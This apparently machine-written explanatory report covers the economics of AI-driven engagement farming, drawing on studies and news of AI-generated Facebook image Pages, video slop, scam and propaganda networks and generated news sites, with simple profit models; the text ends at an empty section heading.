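# Generative AI and the economics of engagement farming on social platforms

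## How engagement farming makes money

Engagement farming means producing posts mainly to collect views, reactions or followers that the producer can turn into money. Producers run pages, channels and accounts on platforms such as Facebook, YouTube, TikTok and X, in numbers ranging from one to hundreds of thousands. The practice is older than generative AI. Around 2016, teenagers in Macedonia used eye-catching fake news on Facebook to send readers to outside websites, where they earned money through Google's advertising service. DiResta and Goldstein (2024) cite that case in *How spammers and scammers leverage AI-generated images on Facebook for audience growth* to show that spammers and scammers often adopt new technology early, because they profit after a new trick starts to work and before platforms respond.

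Engagement farmers rely mainly on engagement bait, which is any post designed to provoke likes, comments or shares. It can be on any subject, from a picture of a cake with a request to rate the baker's first attempt to a provocative question about politics. Farmers who want visitors more than reactions practice traffic arbitrage. They attract visitors at low cost, often from social platforms, and earn more from the advertisements those visitors see than they spend to attract them.

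Large farms need many accounts, which brings them close to what Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, calls coordinated inauthentic behavior (CIB), in which networks of accounts work together and use false identities to mislead people about who is behind them. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) stresses that the company enforces this rule against the deception and coordination, whatever the accounts post. Farming and CIB overlap only in part. Someone who posts bait under a real name from a single page is farming engagement without engaging in CIB, and a government's covert propaganda network is CIB even if it makes no money.

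Operators of many accounts used to leave an obvious trace because they pasted the same text everywhere to save effort. LLM-varied content avoids this trace because a large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind ChatGPT, words the same message differently in each post.

### From attention to income

The most direct income is the creator payout, money a platform pays an account based on the views or engagement its posts receive. *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (2026), a theoretical paper on labels for AI content, models the payout as the revenue from engagement minus a fixed fraction that the platform keeps as commission. In that model, AI-generated work costs less to produce and has its own quality level, but the commission rate is the same. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) describes such rewards as source-blind, meaning that two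 items with equal attention earn the same amount regardless of how they were made. YouTube, for instance, requires creators to disclose realistic AI-generated material but states that disclosure doesn't limit a video's audience or its eligibility for monetization.

Engagement farmers can earn money without the platform's payout program by sending users to outside websites that carry ads. The spam Pages that DiResta and Goldstein examined typically posted an AI-generated image and put a link in the first comment. Some of the links led to sites crowded with ads, and a few of those sites seemed to be mostly AI-written.

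Scammers use the same bait to find victims. In one scheme Meta describes, scammers sent a message about a giveaway prize to people who responded to a post. They then moved them to a site or chat outside the platform, collected their personal details and demanded a fee to release the prize. The original post contains no request for money and serves to identify people who respond. Other operators pose as charities and ask for donations, or sell things. DiResta and Goldstein found Pages that implied they sold the products in their AI-generated pictures, where apparently fake accounts answered commenters who showed interest in buying.

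A farmer can also sell a page to someone who wants a ready-made audience. Some operators buy or steal such pages. Suppliers also create accounts in bulk and leave them dormant, a practice called warehousing, to use later or sell as aged accounts. Meta thinks the people who create these accounts are most likely not the ones who use them, but it cannot rule out a single operator doing both.

Outsiders often have to guess which of these sources of income a page is pursuing. DiResta and Goldstein could infer the aim when a page repeatedly linked to the same website. Other pages were clearly building an audience, but the researchers could not determine their ultimate purpose.

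Payouts and advertising bring in a tiny sum from a large share of views, whereas a scam brings in a large sum from very few viewers. Averaging the income over all views makes the two comparable. If one viewer in 200,000 pays a fraudulent fee of $100 (an invented figure), the scam earns $0.0005 per view. That is five times the rate in the worked example below, which helps to explain why a farmer might prefer fraud to a legitimate payout for the same post.

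### What a farm spends

Engagement farmers have to pay for content, accounts and labor, and for replacing whatever the platform removes. Phone verification for a fake account costs about ten cents on the large social platforms, according to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*. An account with some age or a following takes time to build, so its price has to cover that time as well as the registration.

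The labor a farm needs depends on how it makes money. Every farm needs someone to choose themes, prompt the model and upload the results. A farm that runs scams also has to talk with victims and collect their money. Meta found that AI had not automated fraud from end to end, and it named bottlenecks including setting up convincing entities that can accept funds, moving money without losing the victim's trust and laundering the proceeds. A farm that earns its money from advertising has much less of this work, so its main expenses are content and accounts.

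### Profit per account

A simple model puts the pieces together. Let an account survive for T days on average before the platform removes it. Each day it collects v views, each worth r dollars, and publishes n posts, each costing g dollars. The account itself costs a dollars. Its expected profit is then

T(vr − ng) − a

Daily income is vr, and the daily cost of content is ng. The difference is the daily margin. The farmer collects it for T days, and the total has to cover the cost of the account. The cost g includes every expense that grows with the number of posts, such as the wages of anyone who writes or checks them.

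The figures in this example are invented to keep the arithmetic simple. An account costs $5, lasts 20 days and publishes 20 posts a day. It gets 20,000 views a day at $0.10 per thousand, which brings in $2. If each post costs $0.10 to make, content costs as much as the account brings in, and the farmer loses the $5 paid for the account. Cutting the cost to half a cent per post reduces daily content spending to $0.10, and the farmer makes a $33 profit over the account's life. The table starts from the half-cent case and changes one variable at a time.

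| Invented account | Profit |
|---|---|
| Cheap content: g = $0.005, T = 20 days | $33.00 |
| Each post costs $0.10 instead | −$5.00 |
| Content costs nothing at all | $35.00 |
| The account costs nothing | $38.00 |
| Views double | $73.00 |
| The account lasts 40 days | $71.00 |
| The account lasts 2.5 days | −$0.25 |

Cutting the cost of a post from ten cents to half a cent turns a loss into a profit, but cutting it from half a cent to zero adds only $2. Once content is nearly free, the large gains come from getting more views and keeping accounts active longer. Early removal alone can eliminate the profit. An operator who replaces each account as it disappears spends a/T dollars a day on replacements. That is 25 cents when accounts last 20 days and $2, the entire daily income, when they last two and a half days.

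If each post costs ten cents to produce, the daily margin is zero, so an account that lasts twice as long still loses $5. Aged accounts, varied wording and other ways to make accounts last longer are worth paying for only when content is cheap to generate.

Cheap content also gives a farmer reason to post more. An extra post is worth publishing whenever the additional views it brings earn more than it costs. In the example, a post needs 1,000 additional views to break even if it costs ten cents, but only 50 if it costs half a cent. Publishing many posts that almost nobody looks at can therefore be profitable.

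The model multiplies average views by average survival time, which overstates the profit if popular accounts are removed sooner than others. A few accounts may collect most of the views, and moderators may notice those accounts first.

The example's assumed cost of half a cent is far too high for text, as the prices below show, and somewhat low for pictures. Google lists its cheapest generated images at about 3.4 cents each, or 1.7 cents when the customer submits them in bulk and waits. At 1.7 cents, the example account would still earn about $28. Google charges about ten cents per second for video, so a ten-second clip costs a dollar and needs 10,000 views at the example's rate to cover that cost. At list prices, a video farm needs better-paid views, larger audiences or heavy reuse of its clips.

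One objection to this comparison is that farmers never had to pay anyone to write or photograph original material, since they could steal it. DiResta and Goldstein count both stolen and AI-generated posts as the low-effort content typical of spam, and copying cost almost nothing long before image generators existed. Compared with theft, AI may save little on g, but it provides new material for about the same cost as copied material. This could raise v if the novelty draws attention, and T if platforms find copies more easily than originals. On this view, the gains in v and T matter more than the fall in cost.

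### An early forecast of the savings

*A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (Musser, 2023) was one of the first attempts to estimate the cost of generated posts. It examines how much money a language model could save the operators of covert campaigns to sway opinion. Unlike engagement farmers, these operators don't need income from their posts, but they also need to produce many short texts as cheaply as possible.

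Musser first estimated the cost of posts by human writers. Job advertisements and press reports about Russian operations implied that these writers earned $1.41 to $9.53 an hour and produced 5 to 25 posts an hour. Dividing the hourly wage by the number of posts gives a cost of 6 cents to $1.91 per post, with an average of 44 cents.

Handing the whole job to a model would obviously cost less. Musser thought most operators would not do so, because consistency and quality matter in a campaign, and assumed instead that a person reviews every draft before it goes out. The cost of a usable post then becomes

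(w/(αL) + IC)/p

Here α is how many times faster a person can prompt for and review a draft than write a post from scratch, IC (inference cost) is the cost of running the model for one draft, and p is the share of drafts that are usable, perhaps after a light edit. Dividing by p spreads the cost of rejected drafts over the accepted ones. No data existed on how fast propagandists review drafts, so Musser borrowed a range of 2 to 10 for α from studies of programmers working with AI suggestions.

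The estimates came from 10,000 random draws over these ranges. On average, the model paid for itself once a quarter of its drafts were usable, with a 95% interval from 12% to 51%. If three quarters were usable, an operator would cut costs by about $3 million, or roughly 67%, over ten million posts. The interval for the dollar savings runs from $430,000 to $9.4 million, so the $3 million figure is better read as an order of magnitude. Monitoring by AI companies would offset only part of the savings. If an openly downloadable model were almost as good as the monitored one, monitoring could add at most about $740,000 to the operator's costs, because beyond that point the operator would switch to the open model.

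Prices have since fallen sharply. Musser assumed posts of about 40 tokens, the word fragments AI companies bill by, which would cost $0.0024 per post at GPT-4's price of $60 per million tokens. OpenAI's *Pricing* page still lists GPT-4 at $60 for output, but it lists newer small models at $1.20 and $0.40. At those rates, a post would cost between $0.00002 and $0.00005, excluding the prompt and any hidden reasoning, and ten million posts would cost less than $500. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, found that the price of a fixed level of performance fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the benchmark, though the fastest declines were recent and may not last. The prices customers actually pay fall more slowly because many of them move to better models. Fortune (2026), citing data from the corporate spending platform Ramp, reported that the effective price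 for American businesses dropped about 41% between March and September 2026, from $1.15 to $0.68 per million tokens.

The drop in model prices hardly changes the cost of a post in Musser's formula. With every input at the middle of its range and three quarters of the drafts usable, a reviewed post costs about 9.4 cents. Replacing the one-cent charge for the model with today's $0.00005 lowers that only to 8.1 cents, because nearly all of the expense is the reviewer's time. Musser also noted that labor made up most of the total and that no result depended heavily on the model's price.

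The main saving comes from removing the reviewer. In the invented example above, a farm paying Musser's reviewer would roughly break even, while an unreviewed text farm would keep almost all of its $2 a day. Musser allowed that full automation might suit a campaign meant only to distract, where the quality of individual posts is unimportant. Engagement farming looks closer to that case than to careful persuasion, since a bad post does the farmer little harm. But without review, an account can publish mistakes that give it away and shorten T. Musser cites networks of Twitter accounts that had posted ChatGPT's stock refusals to complete a request.

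The forecast left out much that matters to engagement farming. It covered only text, and its wage figures came from a handful of reports on one country's operations. It also ignored gains in quality, which Musser expected to be considerable because language models produce less of the pasted text and stilted phrasing that had often helped investigators recognize fake accounts. Musser did closely anticipate one part of the profit model, remarking that maintaining a large stock of accounts often costs more than producing the content.

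### What takedown reports count

Survival and reach are hard to observe from outside, so much of the public evidence on large networks comes from takedown reports, in which a platform or an AI company describes networks it has removed. Meta's *Scam Protection Center* reports that the company removed 1.1 billion fake accounts from Facebook in the last quarter of 2025 and found 99.9% of them before anyone reported them. That percentage covers only removed accounts, so it doesn't show how many fake accounts stayed up. The total can rise because Facebook catches more of the fake accounts or because farmers register more, and it counts a returning operator again each time Facebook removes their new account.

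Some kinds of farming are also harder to catch than others. Meta observes that users often take engagement bait for ordinary unwanted content and never report it, while dormant accounts post too little for a classifier to judge. The company describes the general difficulty in a passage about misuse of its own AI assistant, writing that "what we observe is shaped by where and how we look." Its investigators exposed the bait and warehousing networks of 2026 through signs such as clusters of shared devices and odd patterns in account names, so a farm without those signs would have been more likely to go undetected.

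This affects T. The average survival time calculated from takedown reports would be too short, because the reports cover only accounts that have already been removed and miss the most durable ones. Often the reports don't include survival times at all. For the gift-card network described earlier, Meta published the number of accounts and Pages it removed, but not their earnings or how long they had lasted.

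Each platform also counts by its own definitions. Meta removed the gift-card network, which had more than 500,000 accounts and Pages, under its fraud and scam policies, so a measure of coordinated fakery based on CIB cases would exclude it. Yet its accounts worked together and appeared to come from many countries, while Meta traced the core to Nigeria. Measurement methods change as well. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) shows the estimated share of Instagram views that involved nudity or sexual activity rising from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%, and attributes the apparent increase to better training of the reviewers who label the samples. A count of fake accounts could shift for a similar reason.

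Changes in Meta's publication schedule make its reports even harder to compare over time. Meta's (2024) index lists posts on single cases from 2017, monthly reports on coordinated inauthentic behavior from early 2020 and quarterly threat reports from 2022. By the time Meta (2026) updated the index, the reports had become semiannual. One report may list more networks than another only because it covers more months.

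Meta finds AI-generated content in virtually every influence network it disrupts, according to Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists* (2026). This is good evidence that operators have adopted AI tools, but it cannot establish that the tools help them, because it covers only networks that were caught and ordinary users also generate content with AI.

Outside researchers can avoid part of this problem by planting fakes themselves, because they then know how many there are to find. In a 2024 experiment, NATO StratCom COE, a research center on strategic communications, bought fake engagement from commercial sellers and watched how the platforms responded. Most struggled to remove the accounts involved. The researchers credited X with good progress, and it removed half of the fake accounts they had identified.

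## Facebook pages that post AI-generated images

Researchers can also avoid the gaps in takedown reports by studying farms that are still running. DiResta and Goldstein did this with 125 Facebook Pages, the public profiles that businesses and creators use, each of which had posted at least 50 AI-generated images. The preprint, which Stanford Internet Observatory's *How Spammers, Scammers and Creators Leverage AI-Generated Images on Facebook* summarizes, covered 120 Pages, and some news reports still give that number.

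### How the researchers chose the Pages

Engagement farmers in 2023 pasted the same captions under many different pictures. Posts with one common caption, "This is my first cake! I will be glad for your marks," drew more than a million interactions between December 2023 and March 2024. Researchers searched for such phrases in CrowdTangle, a Meta tool for tracking public posts, and collected the Pages that turned up. They then looked at related Pages, such as those that shared the first Page's posts or ran a Facebook Group with it. Facebook users who hunt for AI images supplied more leads, and after several days of this work Facebook began recommending further examples to the researchers.

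Researchers identified the AI-generated images by eye. Some contained plain errors, such as a figure with three hands. Others came in batches of a few dozen that shared a style and subject, such as a batch of wood carvings followed by a batch of sushi plates. Houses and cabins were the most common theme, appearing on 43 of the Pages studied, ahead of children (28), wood carvings (19) and Jesus (13).

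DiResta and Goldstein sorted the Pages by conduct. They called a Page spam if it frequently posted low-effort content and either used clickbait to send people to an outside website or gained followers inauthentically, for example from fake accounts. They called it a scam if its operators deceived followers by stealing, buying or trading control of the Page, gave a false name or address, or sold fake products, so a stolen Page counts as a scam even if no follower loses money. The remaining Pages, which they labeled "other creator," posted AI images often and without disclosure but showed no clear evidence of manipulation.

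The study does not quantify "high frequency," but Michigan Public (2024), reporting on the preprint, wrote that the Pages posted AI content "sometimes dozens of times a day." Several Pages created before image generators became easy to use had increased their posting and moved from links to pictures. Cheap content could explain this by making extra posts worthwhile, but DiResta and Goldstein suggest that the operators may have thought Facebook recommended pictures more readily than links.

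The large followings of the 125 Facebook Pages in the study don't show that AI images attract more people than stolen photographs would, because the study had no comparison group. All the Pages used AI images, and some came to the researchers' attention because Facebook was already recommending them. A proper test would need Pages of similar age, subject and posting rate that differ in their use of AI, or a Page that chooses at random between the two kinds of picture for each post.

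The search was also more likely to find careless operators. It identified Pages by repeated captions and visible errors, mostly on English-language posts, and missed Pages that mixed a few AI images with real ones. Its first step would also have missed an engagement farmer who used a language model to reword every caption.

### Followers, names and owners

In April 2024 the Pages had a median of 81,000 followers and a mean of 146,681, raised by a minority of very large Pages. These numbers are a poor guide to the real audience because fifty of the Pages had changed their names, often from an entirely different subject, and some gained many followers after the change but before they had posted anything that could explain the increase.

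The Page "Life Nature" began in 2011 as "Rock the Nation USA," which posted about a touring band's concerts. It had about 9,400 followers when someone renamed it on December 29, 2023 and started posting AI images. Between December 31 and January 6, it gained another 328,900 followers. The booking agent who had run the Page said hackers had taken it. DiResta told 404 Media, a technology news site, that other Pages had gained 80,000 followers overnight, and blamed click farms, which supply fake likes and followers. If most of Life Nature's new followers were fake too, the thief had little use for the band's small audience and may have wanted the Page for its age.

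Some of the Pages were clearly connected. Six of them, with a combined following of more than 400,000, named "Pil&Pet Corporation" in their introductions, used similar captions and had operators in Armenia, the United States and Georgia. Other sets of Pages declared no connection but recycled one another's posts, moderated the same Facebook Groups or linked to the same websites. Where the evidence of a connection was weakest, the Pages had only captions, images or themes in common, which could also happen if unconnected operators copied the same successful post.

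Outsiders can see a post's reactions and comments but usually not its views, which Facebook publishes only for the 20 most viewed posts of each quarter. In the third quarter of 2023, one of those posts was an AI-generated picture of a kitchen, with 40 million views and 1.9 million reactions. It came from "Cafehailee," a former cooking Page that had switched to AI-generated kitchens. The case shows how widely an unlabeled AI image could spread in 2023, but a post from the quarterly top 20 is not evidence of how many views a typical one received.

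### How the feed supplied an audience

A Page doesn't need followers to reach people on Facebook, because Meta fills part of each user's feed with what it calls unconnected posts, which come from sources the user does not follow. DiResta and Goldstein used Meta's quarterly reports to show that these posts rose from 8% of feed views in the second quarter of 2021 to 24% in the third quarter of 2023. Meta's *Widely Viewed Content Report* (2026) puts them at 39.0% of American feed views in the first quarter of 2026 and 36.6% in the second. Some of these posts come from engagement farms, but the share is unknown because Meta does not separate AI-generated posts from others.

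Facebook picks posts by predicting what each user will do. Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system* lists predictions such as how long someone will look at a post and whether they will share it. The signals used include the type of post and what the user has shared recently. An eye-catching picture can therefore reach people who have never heard of the Page. *Defective, Amplified, Contested* (2026), a study of how people understand "AI slop" (low-quality AI content), cites an interview with Jagjit Chawla, a Facebook vice president of product. Chawla said Facebook treats slop the same as content made by people, so users who like or share it will get more of it.

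In the spring of 2024, Jason Koebler of 404 Media tested how Facebook recommends AI-generated images, using two new accounts. On one, Koebler liked and commented on such images, and within hours they made up at least 80% of the feed. On the other, six of the first ten posts were AI spam. These results probably overstate what an established user saw, because a new account has no friends whose posts could fill the feed, but they do show that a few likes were enough to bring in a steady supply of AI-generated images.

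Recommendation makes a lost account easier to replace, because a new Page whose pictures get reactions can reach a high v in the profit model without first building a following. Recommendation also gives farmers a reason to keep links out of their posts. Meta's figures for the second quarter of 2026 imply that about 0.5% of views of recommended posts involved an outside link, compared with roughly 3% for posts from Pages and people the user followed. Farmers can put links in the first comment instead, and those who earn creator payouts don't need links.

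Some of the reactions came from bots. Koebler messaged about 300 accounts that had left comments such as "Amen" on the most bizarre pictures and received four replies. People who appeared to be carpenters argued about the joists under a more realistic picture of an unfinished deck. Koebler concluded that bots were boosting the bizarre images and that the realistic ones were fooling real people. The lack of replies is weak evidence of bots, since many people ignore messages from strangers, but many of the accounts also had no recent activity of their own. Fake reactions could earn back their cost if they led Facebook to recommend a post to real users.

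### What Facebook paid

In August 2024, 404 Media's *Where Facebook's AI Slop Comes From* traced many of Facebook's AI-generated images to producers in India, Vietnam and the Philippines. Facebook was paying them through its Creator Bonus Program, which rewarded posts that went viral. Producers needed an invitation to join. Gizmodo's *Facebook’s Twisted Incentives Created Its AI Slop Era*, a summary of the investigation, reports that an account could get one by posting consistently. Producers made dozens of images a day with tools such as Microsoft's AI Image Creator. Some posts earned a few cents and others hundreds of dollars.

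The best-documented payment is $431 for a single picture of a train made of leaves. Its producer showed the earnings page during a podcast, where someone remarked, "People don't even make this much money in a month." The remark was about one successful image and wasn't backed by wage statistics, but it helps explain why people with low local incomes took up the work.

Other figures for what Facebook paid came from YouTubers who taught the trade. Gyan Abhishek, who makes tutorials in Hindi, told viewers that Facebook paid $100 for 1,000 likes. Futurism reported that another, Carry Techmind, put the rate at $3 to $10 per 1,000 likes. As a rough check, the kitchen picture from 2023 had about 21 views for every reaction. At that ratio, Techmind's range comes to about $140 to $480 per million views, and Abhishek's figure to about $4,750. Instagram creators quoted $100 to $120 per million views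 in early 2025, so Techmind's claim is far more plausible.

Earnings also depended on where viewers lived. Abhishek said that a Page of fantastical houses, some shaped like roosters and giraffes, earned more per view because its traffic was mostly American. Fazal Rahman, a Pakistani creator, told the BBC in 2025 that a Western view was worth, by his estimate, eight times an Asian one. He thought a Page with 300,000 followers could make $1,000 a month from American, British and other European viewers.

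Some of the Pages in the BBC investigation posted more than 50 times a day, or about 1,500 times a month. A Page like Rahman's that posted this often and paid the list prices given earlier, 1.7 to 3.4 cents per image, would spend $26 to $51 a month on images, at most about 5% of its income. Even if it earned one eighth as much, $125 a month, its income would cover the cost of the images.

The BBC could not verify any creator's earnings. One account in the network, whose posts included invented Holocaust victims, displayed screenshots of $20,000 in income from several platforms and of 1.2 billion views over four months. If both figures cover the same posts, which is uncertain, the account made about $17 per million views. The rate could be so low because much of the audience was in Asia or because many views didn't qualify for payment.

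### From pictures to video

By early 2025 some producers had moved to short videos. Thomas followed the Instagram account FutureRiderUS in *Inside the Economy of AI Spammers Getting Rich by Exploiting Disasters*. Its Russian operator had started a month earlier, when OpenAI released its video generator Sora. The account's clips of futuristic motorcycle rides usually got 20,000 to 30,000 views. During the Los Angeles fires of January 2025 it switched to clips of firefighters rescuing baby animals, and its most popular posts from a roughly 24-hour period got about 94 million views.

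Meta doesn't publish its rates, but several influencers told Thomas that it pays $100 to $120 per million views, almost exactly the rate in the previous section's invented example. If all 94 million views from the one day of hits qualified, they would have been worth about $9,400 to $11,300. An ordinary motorcycle clip with 25,000 views would have earned about $3, so the hits would have earned as much as nearly 3,800 ordinary clips.

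With returns this uneven, it pays to make many attempts. 404 Media's *AI Slop Is a Brute Force Attack on the Algorithms* compares the practice to guessing a password by trying every combination, and describes an AI-generated clip of a creature changing shape in a shopping mall that reached 362 million views. Suppose that each post has a small chance q of becoming a hit, independently of the others. The chance of at least one hit in n posts is then

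1 − (1 − q)^n

If each post has a one in a thousand chance of becoming a hit (an invented figure), a person who posts once a day has a 3% chance of at least one hit in a month, while a farm that posts 50 times a day has a 78% chance. This calculation generously assumes that each post's chance is independent of the others. In practice, posts from one Page share its reputation and audience, and a platform that limits the Page limits all of its posts.

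Farmers can also raise q by learning from earlier posts. When views of the firefighter videos slowed, FutureRiderUS dropped the firefighters and showed only animals running from the flames. It then tried a video about Gaza, which had fewer than 10,000 views after nearly a day, and returned to animals within hours. Generated video makes this testing quick because the operator can change one element of a scene without finding or filming new footage.

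### Selling the method

FutureRiderUS used its fire videos to advertise a $19.99 course that promised earnings of $5,000 a month. Thomas bought it and received a ten-page document, apparently written by ChatGPT, and a screen recording of someone making and uploading a video in seven minutes. The advice was to look up what was trending, generate something similar, add music, post it and repeat several times a day. At the rates Thomas found, a student would need 42 to 50 million views a month to earn that much. One sale of the course earned the seller as much as 170,000 to 200,000 views would, so even a video with a small payout could be worth making as an advertisement.

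A business in how-to advice had also grown up around the picture Pages. Gizmodo mentions dozens of guides on the marketplaces Fiverr and Gumroad, and Telegram channels full of simple English prompts for image generators. The digital media researchers Tang and Wikström (2024) described a growing industry of middlemen who teach others how to profit from AI content. These teachers benefit from optimistic income figures whether or not their students earn that much, which is a reason to distrust most income claims in this trade.

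A larger operation in Sri Lanka farmed engagement and taught others to do the same. *Hate for profit* (2025), by ISD, a research group that studies extremism and disinformation, identified 89 Facebook Pages and 39 groups with a combined 1.6 million followers and members. Most pushed anti-migrant content at British users, though some occasionally posted in favor of immigration. ISD traced them to an "online academy" whose operator taught students to find trending topics with ChatGPT and to earn money from Meta's Content Monetization program. According to Tamil Guardian's *Sri Lankan influencer cashes in on UK anti-migrant disinformation*, the operator claimed to have made $300,000, and the network included students' Pages.

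The academy's operator also told students that AI-generated reels go viral up to ten times faster than other content. Measurements of this would fill the gap in DiResta and Goldstein's study, but no one has made them, and the operator sells lessons. The network's results don't clearly support the claim. Its most viewed post, with 8.3 million views, showed a real political rally in London. Its most popular AI-generated image, of soldiers at the Cliffs of Dover, received 123,000 likes.

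Courses make coordinated accounts harder to identify, since students who use the same prompts and topics will post similar material at similar times even if each works alone. ISD had stronger evidence for linking the Sri Lankan Pages than similar posts alone, because it found that the Pages administered groups together and appeared in the academy's training videos.

The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *The devout Muslim making a living from Islamophobic AI slop* (2026) describes a man in Pakistan who paid other creators to teach him how to earn money on Facebook. He then ran "Britain Today," a Page with 192,000 followers that spread anti-Muslim videos and memes to British users, and said it earned him about $1,500 a month. He said AI tools made nearly everything, including the Page's name, although he also copied footage of protests from other platforms. He now has his own students,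 whom he says he teaches for free.

He told the reporters that his English was poor and he had not understood the posts. They doubted that he could have missed all the visual clues, but the tutorial he sent them needed little English. In it, a creator asks Google's chatbot Gemini for trending news, pastes the summary into a video editor that turns it into a clip, and has ChatGPT make the cover image. Generative AI thus lets people reach British and American audiences they couldn't have written for before, and creators earn more from those viewers. Such a producer would otherwise have had to copy English posts or serve viewers at home for a fraction of the money, so the change is more than a fall in the cost of each post.

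### The trade in 2026

Meta deleted Britain Today's Facebook and Instagram accounts after the Bureau flagged them, but similar networks kept appearing. In May 2026, the Sri Lankan newspaper Daily Mirror (2026) carried a BBC investigation of dozens of linked Facebook and Instagram accounts that posted AI-generated videos of Britain in decline. One Page's stated location was Yorkshire, but someone in Sri Lanka ran it. Its video of an old man crying over his pension had more than 1.3 million views.

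Still images also remain in use. In August 2026, AAP FactCheck's *Australian Holocaust survivors turned into AI clickbait* found accounts, most of them in Pakistan, that illustrated survivors' stories with fake vintage photographs. Some carried an AI label, but many did not. Producers may also be automating the rest of the work. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025), a study of TikTok and Instagram, uses the term "agentic slop" for material that is researched, created and distributed automatically. Such automation would remove much of the work that the academy's students still do in choosing topics and uploading posts.

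The share of such material in an ordinary feed is harder to establish. Science Feedback's *What our second measurement says about misinformation on major platforms in Europe* found AI-generated content in 24% of misleading posts on TikTok and 19% of those on YouTube, and more than 83% of these posts had no label. The samples covered public-interest topics, and the percentages refer only to posts that fact-checkers judged false or misleading. These figures leave out the images of cabins, cakes and rescued animals that make up much of engagement farming, so the share of AI content in a whole feed could be higher or lower.

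Facebook now pays creators more in total, but more people compete for the money. Rest of World's *Creators are Cashing in on a “Facebook Renaissance”* (2026) reports that Facebook's payment program grew from under 3 million participants to 12 million in just over a year, after the company merged its older schemes in October 2024 and began paying for the performance of each post. The Next Web's *Facebook will pay TikTok and YouTube creators up to $3,000 a month* puts the total payout at nearly $3 billion in 2025, up 35% from 2024. That works out to roughly $740 per participant for the year before the merger and $250 for the year after it. The second figure is somewhat too low because many people joined partway through the period, and both figures include musicians, comedians and everyone else in the program. Even so, the $1,500 a month that Britain Today reportedly earned was far above the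 average, and newcomers will usually earn less than such a Page.

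## Websites filled with generated articles

In November 2016, BuzzFeed News counted at least 140 websites about American politics run from the Macedonian town of Veles. The sites earned money from ads, and their owners used Facebook to attract readers. They copied or reworked stories from partisan American sites, and a person had to find, edit and post each one.

### How a visit becomes income

In traffic arbitrage, a site's operator attracts visitors for free through Facebook posts or search results, or buys ads that bring them in for a small fee each. As a page loads, its ad spaces go up for auction on an automated exchange, where advertisers' software bids to show that visitor an ad. The winning advertiser pays for the impression (one display of one ad). The exchange and other intermediaries keep part of the payment, and the site gets the rest.

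Usually nobody at the advertiser has looked at the page where its ad appears. In October 2025, a site called "News 24" published a false story that Coca-Cola had threatened to cancel its Super Bowl sponsorship, though the company doesn't have one. The story carried ads from Expedia, AT&T and other large brands, according to NewsGuard (2026), a company that rates the reliability of news sites.

Suppose an article gets N visits. Each visitor sees k ads, the site receives m dollars per thousand ads, a visit costs c dollars and the article costs A dollars. The profit on the article is

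N(km/1000 − c) − A

The operator pays A once, however many people come, but pays c for every visitor.

In March 2026, DoubleVerify, a company that checks where ads appear, exposed AutoBait, a network of more than 200 sites. Nagornov, Geles and Bader (2026), in *DV Exclusive*, report that the operators left their production system readable in the sites' code. The articles were slideshows that cost four cents a slide to generate. The longest had 56 slides, so they cost $2.24 each.

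Income per visit is harder to estimate. Digiday's *AI ‘girlfriend ads’ are fueling a new wave of MFA sites* covers several networks that paid for ads showing AI-generated women to attract visitors. Together, the networks drew more than 2 million visits a month in early 2026, and DoubleVerify estimated that one of them could earn in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars a year. If that network earned $200,000 a year, it made about $8 per thousand visits if it received all of the traffic, and more if it received only part of it.

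The example below assumes a similar income of one cent per visit, from 20 ads at $0.50 per thousand views. The number of ads, the ad rate, the price of a bought visit and the writer's fee are all invented. The cost of plain text is based on an article of 1,000 tokens at OpenAI's price of $1.20 per million tokens, given earlier.

| Article | Free visits needed to break even | Visits needed if each costs 0.8 cents |
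|---|---|---|
| Generated text without pictures ($0.0012) | 1 | 1 |
| Longest AutoBait slideshow ($2.24) | 224 | 1,120 |
| Article by a paid writer ($20) | 2,000 | 10,000 |

As with cheap posts, an operator with free visitors can profit from articles that hardly anyone reads. Generated content helps less when the operator buys traffic. The example operator spends $80 on 10,000 visits, and replacing the writer with a generated slideshow raises the profit from zero to $17.76. If a visit costs more than a cent, the operator can't make a profit even if the article costs nothing.

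The operator can also raise k by putting more ads on the page. AutoBait's slides had room for up to eight banners each, or 448 on the longest page, and the ads changed every few seconds. Adalytics' *Are Amazon and other ad tech vendors serving ANA members’ ads* describes one person who saw 67 ads for the brokerage Schwab on a single page in less than ten minutes. Few visitors stay that long. *Mesurer l'impact des Sites Gen IA* (Krug and Manach, 2025) found that French readers of generated news sites spent an average of 25 seconds on a page and opened two or three pages a day. The data came from a panel of 20,000 people whose browsing is tracked by the audience-measurement company Médiamétrie.

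### Copying at a larger scale

In June 2024, a reporter at 404 Media paid $365.63 for a website that used ChatGPT to rewrite other outlets' technology news. A freelancer set it up, and it published 53 articles in one day without any work from the reporter. If each visit earned one cent, the site would need about 37,000 free visits to earn back what the reporter paid.

Larger operators publish far more. In *He's found 15 000+ fake AI news sites* (Jordaan, 2026), the French journalist Jean-Marc Manach, who has tracked generated news sites for the outlet Next since early 2024, described some of them. More than 40 French media organizations took legal action against one site that plagiarized about 6,000 articles a day. Manach also saw 500 articles appear in one day under a single journalist's name, including several versions of the same story. Each version gave the operator another chance of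 a recommendation, which is the same brute-force method the video farms use.

The Macedonian operators could copy articles too, but a search engine or the original publisher can easily recognize an exact copy. Manach found that generated sites translated articles from outlets such as Politico and Euronews into French, or paraphrased French articles to avoid accusations of duplicate content. This supports the earlier objection that AI's main advantage over theft is new wording rather than lower cost.

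Automation also lets one operator run many sites. Manach attributes more than three quarters of the sites to fewer than 300 publishers, most of them individuals or tiny companies, and says about 100 of these publishers run more than 20 sites each. AutoBait's operators had more sites than BuzzFeed News found in the town of Veles.

Some of these sites can make money with almost no readers. Press Gazette's *French journalist who uncovered 4000 fake AI news websites* explains that their creators, largely specialists in search rankings, also earn money from backlinks, which are links that make another site look more important to a search engine. A client may pay for these links even if nobody clicks on them. A count of generated sites therefore overstates the number used for traffic arbitrage.

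### How many sites there are

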